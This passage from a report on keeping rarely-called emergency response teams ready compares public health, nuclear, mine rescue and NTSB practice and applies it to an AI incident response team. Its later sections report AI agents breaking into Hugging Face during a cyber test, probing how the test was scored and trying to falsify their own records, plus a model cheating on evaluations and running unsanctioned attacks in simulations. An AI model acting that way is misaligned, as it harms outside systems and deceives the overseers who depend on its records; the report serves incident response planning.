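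Even the busiest members were therefore at home for most of the year. But the evaluators, who interviewed more than 100 people and visited Sierra Leone, found that the team was too small for its three jobs. Most staff reported working beyond their contracted hours. The team put deployments first, and training suffered most. In 2019–20, all deployment activities were complete or on track, compared with 65% of activities for training and other support to partner countries.

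Reservists, who work elsewhere in public health, were supposed to relieve some of the pressure. In 2018, the plan was to deploy each of them at least once every two years to keep up their skills, but research on skill decay supports much shorter gaps. Some staff told the evaluators that the team could have used reservists more, which would have freed core members for research.

### What happens to research when a deployment comes

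Under the team's 2018 strategy, members would do research when not "occupied by outbreak response". In practice, a member could leave a study at two days' notice. The case study found that everyone accepted that outbreak response came first, but nobody had yet written plans for handing research over to university colleagues.

By 2019, Saville and colleagues had described some arrangements that worked. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had appointed a research coordinator, more projects had a second leader, and research assistants and colleagues outside the team covered some absences. Flexible budgets and deadlines also helped. Deployments still delayed some projects, mostly in epidemiology and data science, while social science and microbiology flourished. So the members with the most field practice had the least time for research.

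A second leader helps only if the two don't leave together. If each leader spends two six-week deployments a year away, a project with one leader stands idle for 23% of the year (12 weeks out of 52). With two leaders who deploy independently, both are away only about 5% of the time, but if they always go to the same outbreak, both are away 23% of the time. UK-PHRST often sends several members together, so a colleague on another duty crew, or one who never deploys, is a better choice for second leader.

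The funding made it harder to fit research around deployments. The team had about £500,000 a year for research and kept about 15% of it for studies during outbreaks. The money came from the aid budget and had to be spent within the year, so projects lasted six to twelve months, including time for approvals and staff contracts. A six-week deployment would take up almost a quarter of a six-month project.

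A plague outbreak in Madagascar in late 2017 shows why the team kept a reserve. Members who had deployed there asked for money for an emergency pilot study, got it quickly and started within two weeks. The outbreak was already winding down and they struggled to recruit enough patients, but the pilot still led to a further grant of £1.6 million. According to Saville and colleagues, it also informed new treatment protocols and a large trial of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin.

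The UK Public Health Rapid Support Team's newer research projects seem to last longer. *Five years of the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team* (2021), a post by the UK Health Security Agency, which now runs the team with the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, gives totals of 23 deployments and 40 commissioned research projects. By October 2025, the team had delivered 52 projects in 20 countries. The two project totals may not count the same thing, but if they do, the average fell from eight projects a year to about three. An evaluation by the research company Ipsos also found that short pilot studies had given way to longer work.

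UK-PHRST's website has no later deployment total. Newman's *UK Public Health Rapid Support Team*, undated slides by the team's director, lists at least ten recent or continuing deployments, including responses to Marburg virus in Rwanda and mpox in South Africa. It also mentions a mental health project that switched to preparing for mpox in Uganda. A study that can change its subject like this is less likely to lose its staff to the next emergency, because it becomes part of the response.

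### Whether anyone used the findings

The team published quickly. It had submitted 36 papers and conference abstracts by September 2019, and some researchers wrote an article within four months of starting a study. By comparison, the median journal article from an Epi-Aid took more than two years. It is harder to tell whether health officials used the results.

Itad returned to the team in late 2020 and interviewed 74 people. *UK-PHRST end-point evaluation (final report)* (2021) praised the team's expertise and said it was on track to deliver its planned outputs. But the evaluators found little sign that responders or policymakers in lower-income countries were applying its research. The one exception they gave was a study of protective equipment for Lassa fever, a viral disease that rats spread. That study had influenced national guidelines in Nigeria. The evaluators attributed the limited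 use of the research to the lack of a plan for putting findings into practice, and wanted research topics tied more closely to what responders needed.

The earlier evaluation gave two other examples, the plague protocols in Madagascar and guidelines for treating dengue in the Philippines. That makes three out of about 40 projects, which is probably an undercount. Guidelines can take years to change, and UK-PHRST's *Management response and recommendations action plan* (2021) points out that officials were hard to reach during the pandemic, which may have biased the interviews. Still, the record would be strong only if many examples were missed.

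The choice of topics is a likely cause. Saville and colleagues had found that the team's research themes mainly reflected its members' interests and existing expertise. That helped projects start fast, but it didn't ensure that anyone was waiting for the answers. Nigeria's disease control agency probably was waiting for the Lassa research, since it had asked the team for help with outbreaks in 2018 and 2019, and the guidelines that changed were its own.

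UK-PHRST accepted all six of Itad's recommendations. It promised eight new posts in 2021–22 and a research strategy focused on putting findings into practice, with partners in lower-income countries helping to design the projects.

Ipsos' *Exploratory Evaluation* was mainly about partnerships and training, so it doesn't show whether this worked. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the evaluators reviewed 138 of the team's documents, held 26 interviews and three focus groups, ran case studies in Brazil, Malawi and Uganda, and surveyed partners. In the survey, 82% of partners said the team was helping to strengthen their research capacity, but only 34% said it was helping with learning lessons after an outbreak. Partners chose whether to answer, so satisfied ones may be overrepresented.

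Ipsos also found limited evidence that work begun during deployments had lasting effects on local health systems, and thought the research partnerships were too new to judge. Nobody seems to have reassessed the problem criticised in 2021, so it isn't clear whether the new strategy has fixed it.

The evaluators said the team could put more resources into research, but warned that this would leave less for deployments. UK-PHRST (2024) replied that its remit was response and readiness to respond. It ruled out lending staff to partners for longer than its limit of 8 to 12 weeks per deployment. It also reported that the team had grown and that its training and support activities had risen from 22 in 2022–23 to 54 in 2023–24, or about one a week. Technical staff who also deploy lead some of these activities.

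UK-PHRST paid both evaluators, but they were willing to criticise it. The case study is less independent, because its authors worked closely with the team and an ethics committee at the London School, one of the two partners, approved it. None of the four assessments tested whether doing research maintains responders' skills. Ipsos found only limited evidence that the team's own skills had grown through its partnerships, and partners were reluctant to judge this.

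An epidemiologist who analyses data from a past outbreak uses many of the same methods as in a live one, but without the time pressure. A logistician probably gets much less from a research project, and the team's logistician was also among the members partners seldom requested.

### When research suits a quiet period

Research suits responders best when they can stop it immediately, when it answers a question that a past response raised, and when nobody outside the team sets its schedule. The work of the two agencies shows how often projects meet all three conditions.

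| Kind of research or related work | Can it wait six weeks? | Did a past response raise the question? | Who sets the timetable? | Suitable for a duty crew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in test results already on file, such as the NTSB's drug study | Yes | Yes, many small cases did | The team | Yes, with a statistician |
| Review of similar failures in closed cases, such as the Cessna 210 part | Yes | Yes | The author | Yes |
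| Six-month project on money that expires | Only if a colleague takes over | Sometimes | The funder | Only with a second leader who stays |
| Study of patients during an outbreak, such as the plague pilot | No | Yes | The outbreak | No, but a crew can prepare the design in advance |
| Training course for a partner country | No, once people have booked travel | Sometimes | The partner | Only with a stand-in trainer |

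It helps a great deal if the evidence is already on file, as with the NTSB's small cases. A study of existing records can take as long as the team's emergencies require, provided that somebody writes down how far it has got before the team leaves.

When a research question comes from a past response, the people who faced the problem know what answer would have helped, and the agency that invited them may be ready to use it. This is probably why the Lassa study had an effect when so many others didn't, though one success is weak evidence.

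But such questions often involve outside partners, who have their own timetables. Many of UK-PHRST's projects had to wait for ethical approval or for relationships to develop, regardless of deployments. Ipsos found that research partners wanted the team to be more involved at every stage, which a member who may leave at 48 hours' notice can't safely promise. It is usually better for the partner to lead such a study and for the responder to contribute parts that can arrive late.

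Responders can also use quiet periods to prepare for research they will have to do in a hurry. UK-PHRST's revised 2019 strategy proposed writing study designs before an outbreak so that researchers could adapt them when one began. In Madagascar, even a two-week start was too slow, and a study whose design already had most of its approvals might have reached more patients.

A team also needs a way to collect questions while its members still remember them. Saville and colleagues found that UK-PHRST's deployments did not routinely end with an action plan or an assessment of what the country still needed. Newman now lists identifying research opportunities during deployments as a practice that works. A returning crew could spend an hour listing the questions it couldn't answer while deployed, and whoever is at home next quarter could start with those that existing records might answer.

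## Exercises and tests for teams that are almost never called

Small cases, surveillance and research all depend on real events. Some teams prepare for emergencies so rare that a member may retire without seeing one, and few smaller events are similar enough to practise on. Their managers have to stage emergencies and decide how often to do so, who assesses the results and what happens to people who do badly. US authorities have answered these questions differently for nuclear plant operators, mine rescue teams and the National Guard crews that respond to chemical, biological and radiological attacks.

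### Nuclear plant operators

Reactor operators are busy running the plant every day, but the serious accidents they train for almost never happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American civilian reactors, has set out in great detail how to keep operators ready for them.

Each operator holds a personal licence for one plant. The federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* require the operator to complete a requalification programme of up to 24 months and then promptly start the next. Each programme includes a written exam, and the operator takes an operating test every year. Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and the shift handovers, before resuming licensed work.

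The rules also list 27 manoeuvres and faults for operators to rehearse, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the other 15, such as a broken main steam line, every two years. Most of these faults can't safely be caused in a running reactor, so operators rehearse them in a simulator that closely copies their own control room. With the NRC's approval, a plant can replace the standard list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job.

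Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors in the American South, wrote in *National Safety Month* (2021) that its operators spend one week in training for every five weeks of work. That is eight or nine weeks a year, or about 350 hours. Operators on that schedule seldom go much longer than five weeks without training, which is well within the three-month limit that the research on skill decay suggests for diagnosis.

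A nuclear plant writes, runs and marks its own operators' tests. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), a manual for inspectors, gives the minimum contents. Each operator does at least five individual tasks and takes part in at least two simulator scenarios with a crew. At least 40% of the tasks must be "alternate path", meaning that the usual procedure fails partway and the operator has to find another way to complete the task. Inspectors count a one-step task as too easy and one with more than 30 steps as too hard. A scenario needs at least five malfunctions, and at least one must come after the crew has started its emergency procedures.

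NRC inspectors check the plant's testing. Every two years, at least two of them spend about a week on site. They review at least ten tasks and four scenarios, watch some of the tests, and see whether they agree with the plant's decisions on who passed. Inspectors also watch operators four times a year in training and four times a year in the real control room, when the plant is doing something risky or unusual. The budget for all of this is only about 82 inspector hours a year at a typical site.

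An operator or crew that fails gets more training and a new test, whose tasks must differ enough that the correct actions change. If more than 20% of a plant's operators or crews fail, the NRC records a performance deficiency, although this is usually not a breach of the rules. A failure rate of 50% or more can lead to a full review of the plant's training. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's exams, it can set its own.

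The percentages are crude when there are few crews. A plant with four crews goes over 20% if one fails, while a plant with six can have one failure without a finding. The invented AI team has only three crews, so its manager would learn more from the list of mistakes than from a failure rate.

### Mine rescue teams

Operators of underground coal mines must have at least two rescue teams available whenever miners are below ground. *Criteria to Certify Coal Mine Rescue Teams*, a summary by the Mine Safety and Health Administration, traces the current certification system to a 2006 law, which Congress passed after an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia left 12 miners dead. Many rescuers work at a mine and serve on the team as an extra duty.

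A new mine rescue team member takes a 20-hour course on the team's breathing apparatus. After that, *Training for mine rescue teams*, CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rule, requires each member to train for at least 96 hours a year, including at least eight hours every two months. Some of this training must take place at the mines the team covers, because rescuers need to know the layout and ventilation before smoke fills the tunnels.

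Ninety-six hours is a little over a quarter of the training Southern Nuclear's operators get. The minimum of eight hours every two months stops a mine from holding all of the year's training in two weeks. But if the mine counts in fixed two-month blocks, a member could train in the first week of January and the last week of April, almost four months apart, and still comply. The minimum accounts for only 48 of the 96 hours, so managers can choose when to hold the rest.

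The main tests for mine rescue teams are contests, and members must take part in at least two local ones a year. Teams work through a staged mine emergency while judges mark their mistakes. MSHA's *Mine Rescue Training* calls contests and simulations an essential part of training because they give teams hands-on experience of different hazards.

Judges certify the contest results, but under the 2008 rule, published on govinfo, the mine operator certifies the team to MSHA's district manager. The yearly criteria require members to take part in contests but list no minimum score, so a team that came last in both contests could apparently still qualify. The contests give rescuers practice and feedback, but the team's certification shows little about how well they did.

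Some states run their own mine rescue teams, staffed by full-time employees who inspect mines or train other rescuers. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, an exception in the rules lets these employees count their regular job as half of their required training, or 48 hours a year. They still have to enter two contests and train at the mines they cover. Regulators have accepted that related daily work keeps some skills in use but can't replace rehearsing a rescue with the rest of the team.

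### Civil Support Teams

The National Guard has 57 Weapons of Mass Destruction Civil Support Teams, with at least one in every state. Each has 22 full-time members who identify chemical, biological and radioactive substances and advise the local officials in charge. Attacks with such weapons are extremely rare in the United States, so the teams spend much of their time training, checking suspicious substances, and standing by at large public events.

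Unlike most exercises, standby duty at public events is useful to people outside the team. The team packs its vehicles, travels, sets up its laboratory and radios, and works beside the police and fire officers it would meet in an emergency. Occasionally an emergency happens at the event itself. The Massachusetts team was already on duty at the Boston Marathon in 2013 when two bombs exploded, so its members could check for chemical or radioactive contamination without having to travel. On nearly all other standby days, the team detects nothing dangerous, and its members get no practice at interpreting a difficult result or deciding whom to evacuate. The number of events a team attends is therefore a poor measure of those skills.

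Outsiders decide whether a team is ready. Federal law bars a new team from responding to an attack until the Defense Department has certified its skills, training and equipment. This requirement delayed the first ten teams, which the Pentagon had wanted ready by January 2000. None had been certified a year later, when the department's inspector general criticised the programme's management. After certification, US Army North, a command outside the Guard, evaluates each team in a staged incident about every 18 months. The consequences for a certified team that later does badly are less clear.

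In 2006 congressional auditors found the existing teams generally trained, staffed and equipped for their main mission, but found confusion about how far they should prepare for other work, such as helping after hurricanes. A team with spare capacity attracts requests for such work. Some of it is useful practice, but some takes up time the team needs to rehearse for its own emergencies.

### Choices in designing a test

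The three systems make different choices about the length of training and about who judges it.

| | Nuclear operators | Mine rescue teams | Civil Support Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 350 hours a year at one company | At least 96 hours a year | Full-time job, shared with standby duty |
| Main test | Yearly | Two contests a year | About every 18 months |
| Who judges it | The plant, with NRC inspectors checking | Contest judges | Army North |
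| Whose result counts | Each operator's and each crew's | Members must take part | The team's |
| After a poor result | Retraining and a different test | No minimum score in the yearly criteria | No deployment before first certification |

All three rely mainly on scheduled tests. The NRC tells the plant when its inspectors are coming, which lets the inspectors read the exams beforehand and the plant keep enough people on shift while others sit the test. But people revise for a date they know, so a scheduled test measures how good they can be after preparation. A response team also needs to know how good it is without preparation, and it can find out part of this with a surprise call-out, in which the duty crew has to answer, assemble and show that its equipment works. That takes an hour or two and does little harm if a real case interrupts it. A surprise exercise lasting several days could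 leave the crew tired when a real call comes, so it makes more sense to schedule long ones.

Testing only the whole crew can hide a weak member, because a colleague may notice the alarm that person missed. The NRC's *Summary Of Licensed Operator Requalification Inspection Program Findings* (1995) warned plants that a crew-based simulator test does not ensure that each operator is evaluated individually. Individual tests miss other faults, such as two people each assuming that the other has called the grid operator. Plants therefore use both kinds of test, and response teams have the same reason to. In an AI team, one member might take a timed test of copying a running system's memory alone, and the crew might be tested on agreeing whether to shut that system down.

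Insiders know the equipment and can test often, but they work with the people they mark. The NRC therefore lets the plant do the testing and has inspectors re-mark a sample. This costs much less than sending outside examiners to every test, but it depends on the plant being willing to record failures. The rules encourage this, since a single failure leads to retraining and even a failure rate above 20% is not usually a violation. A manager who could lose the team's budget over one bad result would have a strong reason to set easy tests.

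Small teams have a harder time finding outside examiners. Army North can compare 57 similar teams, but an AI response team may be the only one of its kind in the country. It could exchange examiners with a foreign counterpart, or ask one company's responders to mark an exercise about another company's system.

The last choice is how much people should know about the scenario beforehand. Nuclear operators know the list of possible faults, but not which ones they will face or in what order. Plants test different crews in different weeks, and fewer than half of the tasks in a later test can come from earlier ones, so a test with five tasks can reuse two at most. People who have finished may have to stay apart from those still waiting, and operators who helped to write the questions can't be tested on them.

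Repeated questions don't always raise scores. In one case of excessive overlap, the NRC and the plant found that operators did about as well on the repeated parts as on exams with no repeats. Some repetition also lets a manager compare one year with the next. But the airline pilots who rehearsed familiar instrument failures did no better than others when the failure was a surprise, so a test of diagnosis needs mostly unseen faults. Under the alternate-path rule, an examiner can create these with little effort by taking a task that everyone knows and making one step fail.

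### Whether test scores predict real performance

It is hard to find evidence that people who do well in these tests do better in real emergencies. The NRC has decades of results, and its *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) explains how it uses them. The 20% threshold, and the 40% threshold at which a plant gets extra inspections, are based on expert judgement. The NRC says operating experience has shown that the thresholds work, but gives no figures comparing scores with later errors.

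Some of the cases it describes show that the connection can be loose. At one plant, breaches of exam security affected most or all of the operators. Inspectors found no evidence that anyone had made an error in the plant as a result, or would have failed an honest exam. After a statistical and qualitative analysis, they still rated the breaches above the lowest level of significance. The NRC lists other causes of operator error, including poor procedures, stress, awkward equipment and too little time. A badly written procedure can still lead a crew with a good score into error, unless the crew finds the mistake during the test.

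It is hard to test whether exercise scores predict performance in major cases, partly because those cases are so rare. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, which would be a useful link. Researchers would need about 85 independent pairs of scores and outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The invented AI team has three major cases a year, and the eight people on a case share its outcome, so each case supplies only one independent pair and collecting 85 would take about 28 years. Teams would have to pool their results or compare exercise scores with work on small cases, which are much more common.

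Testing also removes some of the evidence about whether scores predict performance in an emergency. Operators who fail may leave shift work until they have retrained, so nobody sees how they would have handled an emergency before retraining. A study of the operators still on duty would lack the lowest scores and so would understate the link between scores and performance.

A short test is only a rough measure of skill, even on the day it is taken. If a test has five equally hard tasks and a pass mark of four, someone who normally gets 90% of such tasks right would pass 92% of the time, but someone who gets only 70% right would still pass 53% of the time. Five more tasks next quarter would separate the two better, and a manager can add up each person's results over a year without giving anyone a longer test.

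For now, the case for exercises rests mostly on research showing that people forget less when they perform a task from time to time and improve when they get feedback. That is enough to justify exercises, but a good score is only weak evidence that a team is ready. A bad score is more informative, since a crew that can't find its own equipment in a drill is unlikely to do better at an accident.

### The NTSB's training centre

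An agency can also spend heavily on training facilities and get little practice for its own people. The NTSB opened a training centre in Ashburn, Virginia, in August 2003, on a 20-year lease from George Washington University. According to the NTSB's *Training Center* page, the centre was meant to improve the skills of the agency's staff and make its expertise more widely available.

In its 2006 audit, GAO found that the centre had used less than 10% of its classroom capacity in each of the past two fiscal years. The classrooms were empty for all of October 2005 and March 2006. Costs had exceeded revenue by $6.3 million in fiscal year 2004 and by $3.9 million in 2005. Rent was $2.5 million a year, and the agency had paid $499,000 to move the wreckage of TWA Flight 800 there for use in classes.

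Only about 16% of the 1,066 students in fiscal year 2006, or roughly 170 people, were NTSB staff. None of that year's 22 class sessions was just for the agency's investigators. GAO expected 97% of the training that staff had requested for the year to take place elsewhere.

GAO spoke to 25 investigators and writer-editors, and the ten who had taken or taught courses at the centre thought the courses were excellent. But none of the staff GAO asked planned to attend in 2007. Some lived too far away. Others wanted courses on new transport technology or the skills of an investigator-in-charge, which the centre didn't offer. Eight said that workshops run by aircraft and car manufacturers were more useful. The centre had one required course for aviation investigators and no refresher training, which experienced staff would have needed most.

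The building could not have paid for itself by replacing outside courses either, because the NTSB was spending about $1 million a year on those, less than half the rent. The agency had committed to the building for 20 years before working out a core curriculum for its staff.

Managers then leased the offices to the Federal Air Marshal Service in 2007 and about a third of the classroom space to the Department of Homeland Security in 2008. GAO reported in 2013 that classroom use had risen to 18% in fiscal year 2007 and had stayed above 60% since 2009. The centre was recovering about half of its costs, and the deficit had fallen to $2.1 million. The agency had also increased its own use, but the 60% figure is a poor measure of how much its investigators practised, because the third leased to Homeland Security would make up more than half of it if that space counted as fully used.

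Shortly before the lease ran out, the agency announced that it would dismantle the TWA wreckage. NTSB (2021) explained that 3-D scanning and drone photography had made the reconstruction less relevant to teaching modern methods. The reconstruction had been used for nearly 20 years, but an AI team could expect to replace its own training aids much sooner. Between 2015 and 2019, the centre and the agency's other courses trained an average of 2,622 students a year. The agency had about 400 employees, so most of these students must have been outsiders, unless each employee took several courses.

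The NTSB's training centre closed in January 2023, and the agency stopped offering training to outsiders. Its investigators now take some specialist courses at the Transportation Safety Institute, a federal school. In 2006, GAO found that training there cost $18.64 per student hour, compared with $55.71 at the NTSB's centre. NTSB staff completed nearly 3,000 courses in fiscal year 2025, about seven each, according to the agency's budget request. That total includes both classroom and online courses, and probably compulsory ones on subjects such as computer security, so it doesn't show whether an engine specialist is any better at examining engines.

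Nuclear plants also spend a great deal on training facilities, but they can keep them in use because the simulator copies the operators' own control room, the roster includes time for training, and people who skip it can lose the right to do their job. The NTSB's investigators had an excellent building but none of these three conditions. An AI team might first list the skills that fade fastest and schedule practice for them, then decide whether it needs more than a meeting room and some computers.

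### Exercises for AI incidents

CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, ran its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They worked through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system and discussed what information they could share, how companies and agencies would contact each other, and where they could work together.

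CISA ran its first exercise to find gaps in response plans and information sharing. It held a second in September 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025, mainly on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents. The first exercise was probably worth the roughly 200 hours of people's time it took, since companies that have never spoken to each other lose time at the start of a crisis. But it tested only coordination, so nobody had to recover a deleted log or work out why a model had misbehaved, and CISA doesn't seem to have scored the participants.

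Teams can also rehearse through role-play. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies, describes 60-minute exercises about fictional AI failures. In one, a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting faked videos is biased, just as officials are relying on it to judge a video that could cause an international crisis. The players have to decide what to do with a tool they no longer trust. They practise judgement under pressure but don't examine a real model, and the slides give no results.

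The two exercises also prepare people for different incidents. CISA's was about an attack. In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 found no attacker in 95% of them. The cases came from public reports, and companies often don't disclose attacks, so the true share of attacks was probably higher. It may be higher still now that AI agents can break into other systems on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026. A team that rehearsed only cyberattacks would still get little practice at recognising a system that had failed without being attacked.

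Technical exercises would need more time. Brennen warns that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong, and recommends having a plan for what to do with the system meanwhile. A team can rehearse that decision at a table in an hour, but not the search for a cause. The guidebook's topics include procedures for reproducing an incident and for tracking who has handled the evidence. A team could test individuals on both. A responder would receive a misbehaving system and partial logs, and would have to preserve a copy, reproduce the failure and explain it, while an examiner who knows the planted fault keeps time.

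Federal guidance from October 2026 tells organisations that train or test powerful agents to run drills. But few public accounts of AI exercises have appeared since CISA's first two, and the exercises described here tested no technical skill. Companies may be running harder exercises in private, and they have a reason not to publish the results, since a list of what their responders missed would help an attacker.

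Technical exercises need regular updates. When nuclear plants use a simulator to give applicants their required experience at the controls, it has to model the reactor's most recent load of fuel. This is manageable because plants refuel only every 18 to 24 months. An AI team would have to update its practice systems whenever a widely used model changed, perhaps several times a year. It could save some work by keeping the scenario and the planted fault and replacing only the model, but someone would first have to run the exercise to check that the new model still fails in the same way.

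## Choosing steady work for an AI response team

An AI response team that rebuilt its practice systems for every major release would have to do so about every two months for each developer. OpenAI released nine numbered versions of its main model from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, one every 58 days on average, according to the dates in endoflife.date's volunteer-maintained tracker, *OpenAI API models*. That count excludes smaller models and special versions for chat and coding. Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, one every 57 days. The Chinese company Z.ai took 59 days to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

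A planner therefore needs some idea of how fast an AI responder's knowledge goes out of date.

### How long knowledge of one model stays useful

After releasing a new version of a model, the developer keeps the old one running for a while on its API, the interface that other companies' products use to send the model requests. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's matching page give the shutdown dates.

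| Model | Released | Leaves the developer's API | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |
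| GPT-5.2-Codex (for coding) | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 months |

Several versions are therefore in service at any time. Anthropic was still running six versions of Opus in early December 2026. The same model can last longer in one product than in another. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the date GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT, four months after its release, but companies can use it through the API until April 2027. In many cases, a responder will first have to find out which version was running.

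A downloadable model has no shutdown date, because its developer can't switch off the copies people already have. In 2026 AISI found that recent downloadable models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A team that studies a closed model's abilities in spring may therefore have a fair idea of what downloadable models can do by autumn.

Suppose the share of a responder's knowledge that still applies halves every h months. After t months, the share left is 2^(−t/h). With h = 6, that is 71% after three months, 50% after six and 25% after a year.

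Nobody has measured h, the half-life of a responder's knowledge, and six months is an assumption. If a new model comes out every two months, a six-month half-life means that each release makes about a fifth of that knowledge wrong or irrelevant. If each release changed only a tenth, h would be about 13 months and roughly half the knowledge would survive a year. A team could estimate its own h by writing down 50 specific findings about a model and testing them on its successors. If 38 of the 50 still held after four months, h would be about ten months.

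Skills are lost to obsolescence as well as forgetting. By Tatel's figures, after three months without practice people keep about 68% of the accuracy they gained in training. If 71% of that is still relevant, and the two losses are independent, about 48% of the original gain is still useful. After six months, the figure is 26%. These estimates are rough because they combine a measure of performance with a measure of relevance, but three months seems the longest sensible gap between practice sessions for any skill that depends on a particular model.

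### What goes out of date and what lasts

Responders' knowledge of a particular model's quirks goes out of date first. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. A responder relying on experience with the earlier models would have underestimated how often the new one did this.

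Tools change almost as fast. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that its Evals service, which customers used to test models, would close on 30 November, so a team that kept its tests there had less than six months to move them. In October Anthropic removed a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the newest version of its API. Turning temperature down is a common way to reproduce a failure. Without it, a responder has to run the same request many times and count the failures. If a failure happens in 5% of runs, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

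Test suites stop working when models learn to cheat on them. In July 2026 AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can no longer trust the score alone and have to read the record of how the model got it.

AISI's testing software, Inspect, has lasted much better than the tests it runs. AISI published it in April 2024 and was still building new tools on it in 2026. Emergency procedures seem to be similar, in that the order of work stays the same while the work itself changes. Saul, the Amazon speaker at NIST's May workshop, called the four standard phases of response (preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review afterwards) proven but in need of rethinking for AI.

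Three skills seem likely to stay useful to AI responders for as long as they have to crash investigators, because they don't depend on how a particular model behaves. They are saving evidence before somebody destroys it, interviewing the people who ran the system, and working out which of several causes fits the facts.

How quickly knowledge goes out of date matters for how a team spends its training time. If someone learns at a steady rate for T months and the knowledge has a half-life of h months, the amount that still applies is (h/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)) months' worth, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If knowledge of current models has a half-life of six months, a responder who studies them for two years has about eight months' worth of useful knowledge. One who studies skills with a half-life of five years, which is a guess, would have about 21 months' worth. After ten years, the figures are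 about 9 and 65.

By this account, knowledge of particular AI models soon stops accumulating, however long someone stays on the team. But the team still needs that knowledge, because a responder who knows nothing about the system involved in an emergency will lose days. It makes sense to spend dedicated training time on lasting skills and to learn about particular models through steady work, as long as that work involves current ones.

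### What one real response needed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The outside investigation that followed is the best public record of what responding to an AI incident involves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes both what the investigators found and how they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

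They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, about two and a half weeks after the break-in, and started work on its premises that evening. The plan was for two days, but they went back twice and spent six days there in all. They published on 26 August.

The extra visits happened because the investigators doubted they had all the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the break-in, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and traced a quarter. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and with these they traced 93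 out of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

This check was much like an EIS officer's comparison of hospital records with case reports. It needed no special knowledge of OpenAI's models, and it changed the findings. The investigators discovered on their second-to-last day that agents had been trying to falsify their own records (Cotra, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026), so a two-day visit would have missed it.

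Other tasks from the investigation also match the list of lasting skills. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators rebuilt a timeline from moments when an agent saw a clock, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also questioned nine of the company's researchers. Some evidence was unavailable by the time they arrived. On 6 July, after an earlier security problem, OpenAI had replaced the server that agents were using to exchange messages, which erased the messages. After the break-in, it locked away the model that did most of the damage, so nobody could question it. Both steps were reasonable precautions, but they show why responders should ask for a copy of the evidence before a company takes such steps.

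The investigators couldn't reach OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. To analyse the records, they used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model, which is 4% of the $10 million that the Associated Press reported as CAISI's yearly allocation. OpenAI raised the rate limit on that access tenfold between the first visit and the last. The model's cyber safeguards hindered the analysis at first, and the investigators called access to a version without them crucial. A response team could arrange data access, computing and a suitable model in advance, and would otherwise lose days in an emergency.

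Three people for four weeks is at most 12 person-weeks, a quarter of the 48 that the invented team's crew of eight would spend on a six-week case. But the agreement covered only seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved. It left out how far the intruders got, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how the behaviour arose in training. A government team would probably have to answer those questions too, so eight people for six weeks seems reasonable.

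Cotra lists five things she got wrong at the start. She had expected a few agents acting separately but found about 1,200 in contact with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. She had also assumed they were trying to get the answers to their test, but most were trying to find out how it was scored.

Cotra's knowledge was about as current as an outsider's could be. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, she and Wijk had led a study of the risk from AI agents inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March and that each company provided access to its most capable internal models. Her expectations were under four months old at the time of the break-in. This is one person's account, and nobody else outside OpenAI had seen anything on that scale either. Still,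 the routine study had given the investigators working methods and a relationship with OpenAI that were useful in July, although their expectations of how agents would behave were already out of date.

### Five questions for each task

A planner can put the same five questions to any candidate for the steady workload:

1. Does it use the skills that an emergency needs?
2. Does it keep people working with current models?
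3. Does it involve the same access and tools as a response?
4. Can people put it down at once?
5. Is the result useful to anyone outside the team?

The second is the one that an NTSB manager would rarely need to ask. The others would suit any standing response team.

### Testing new models

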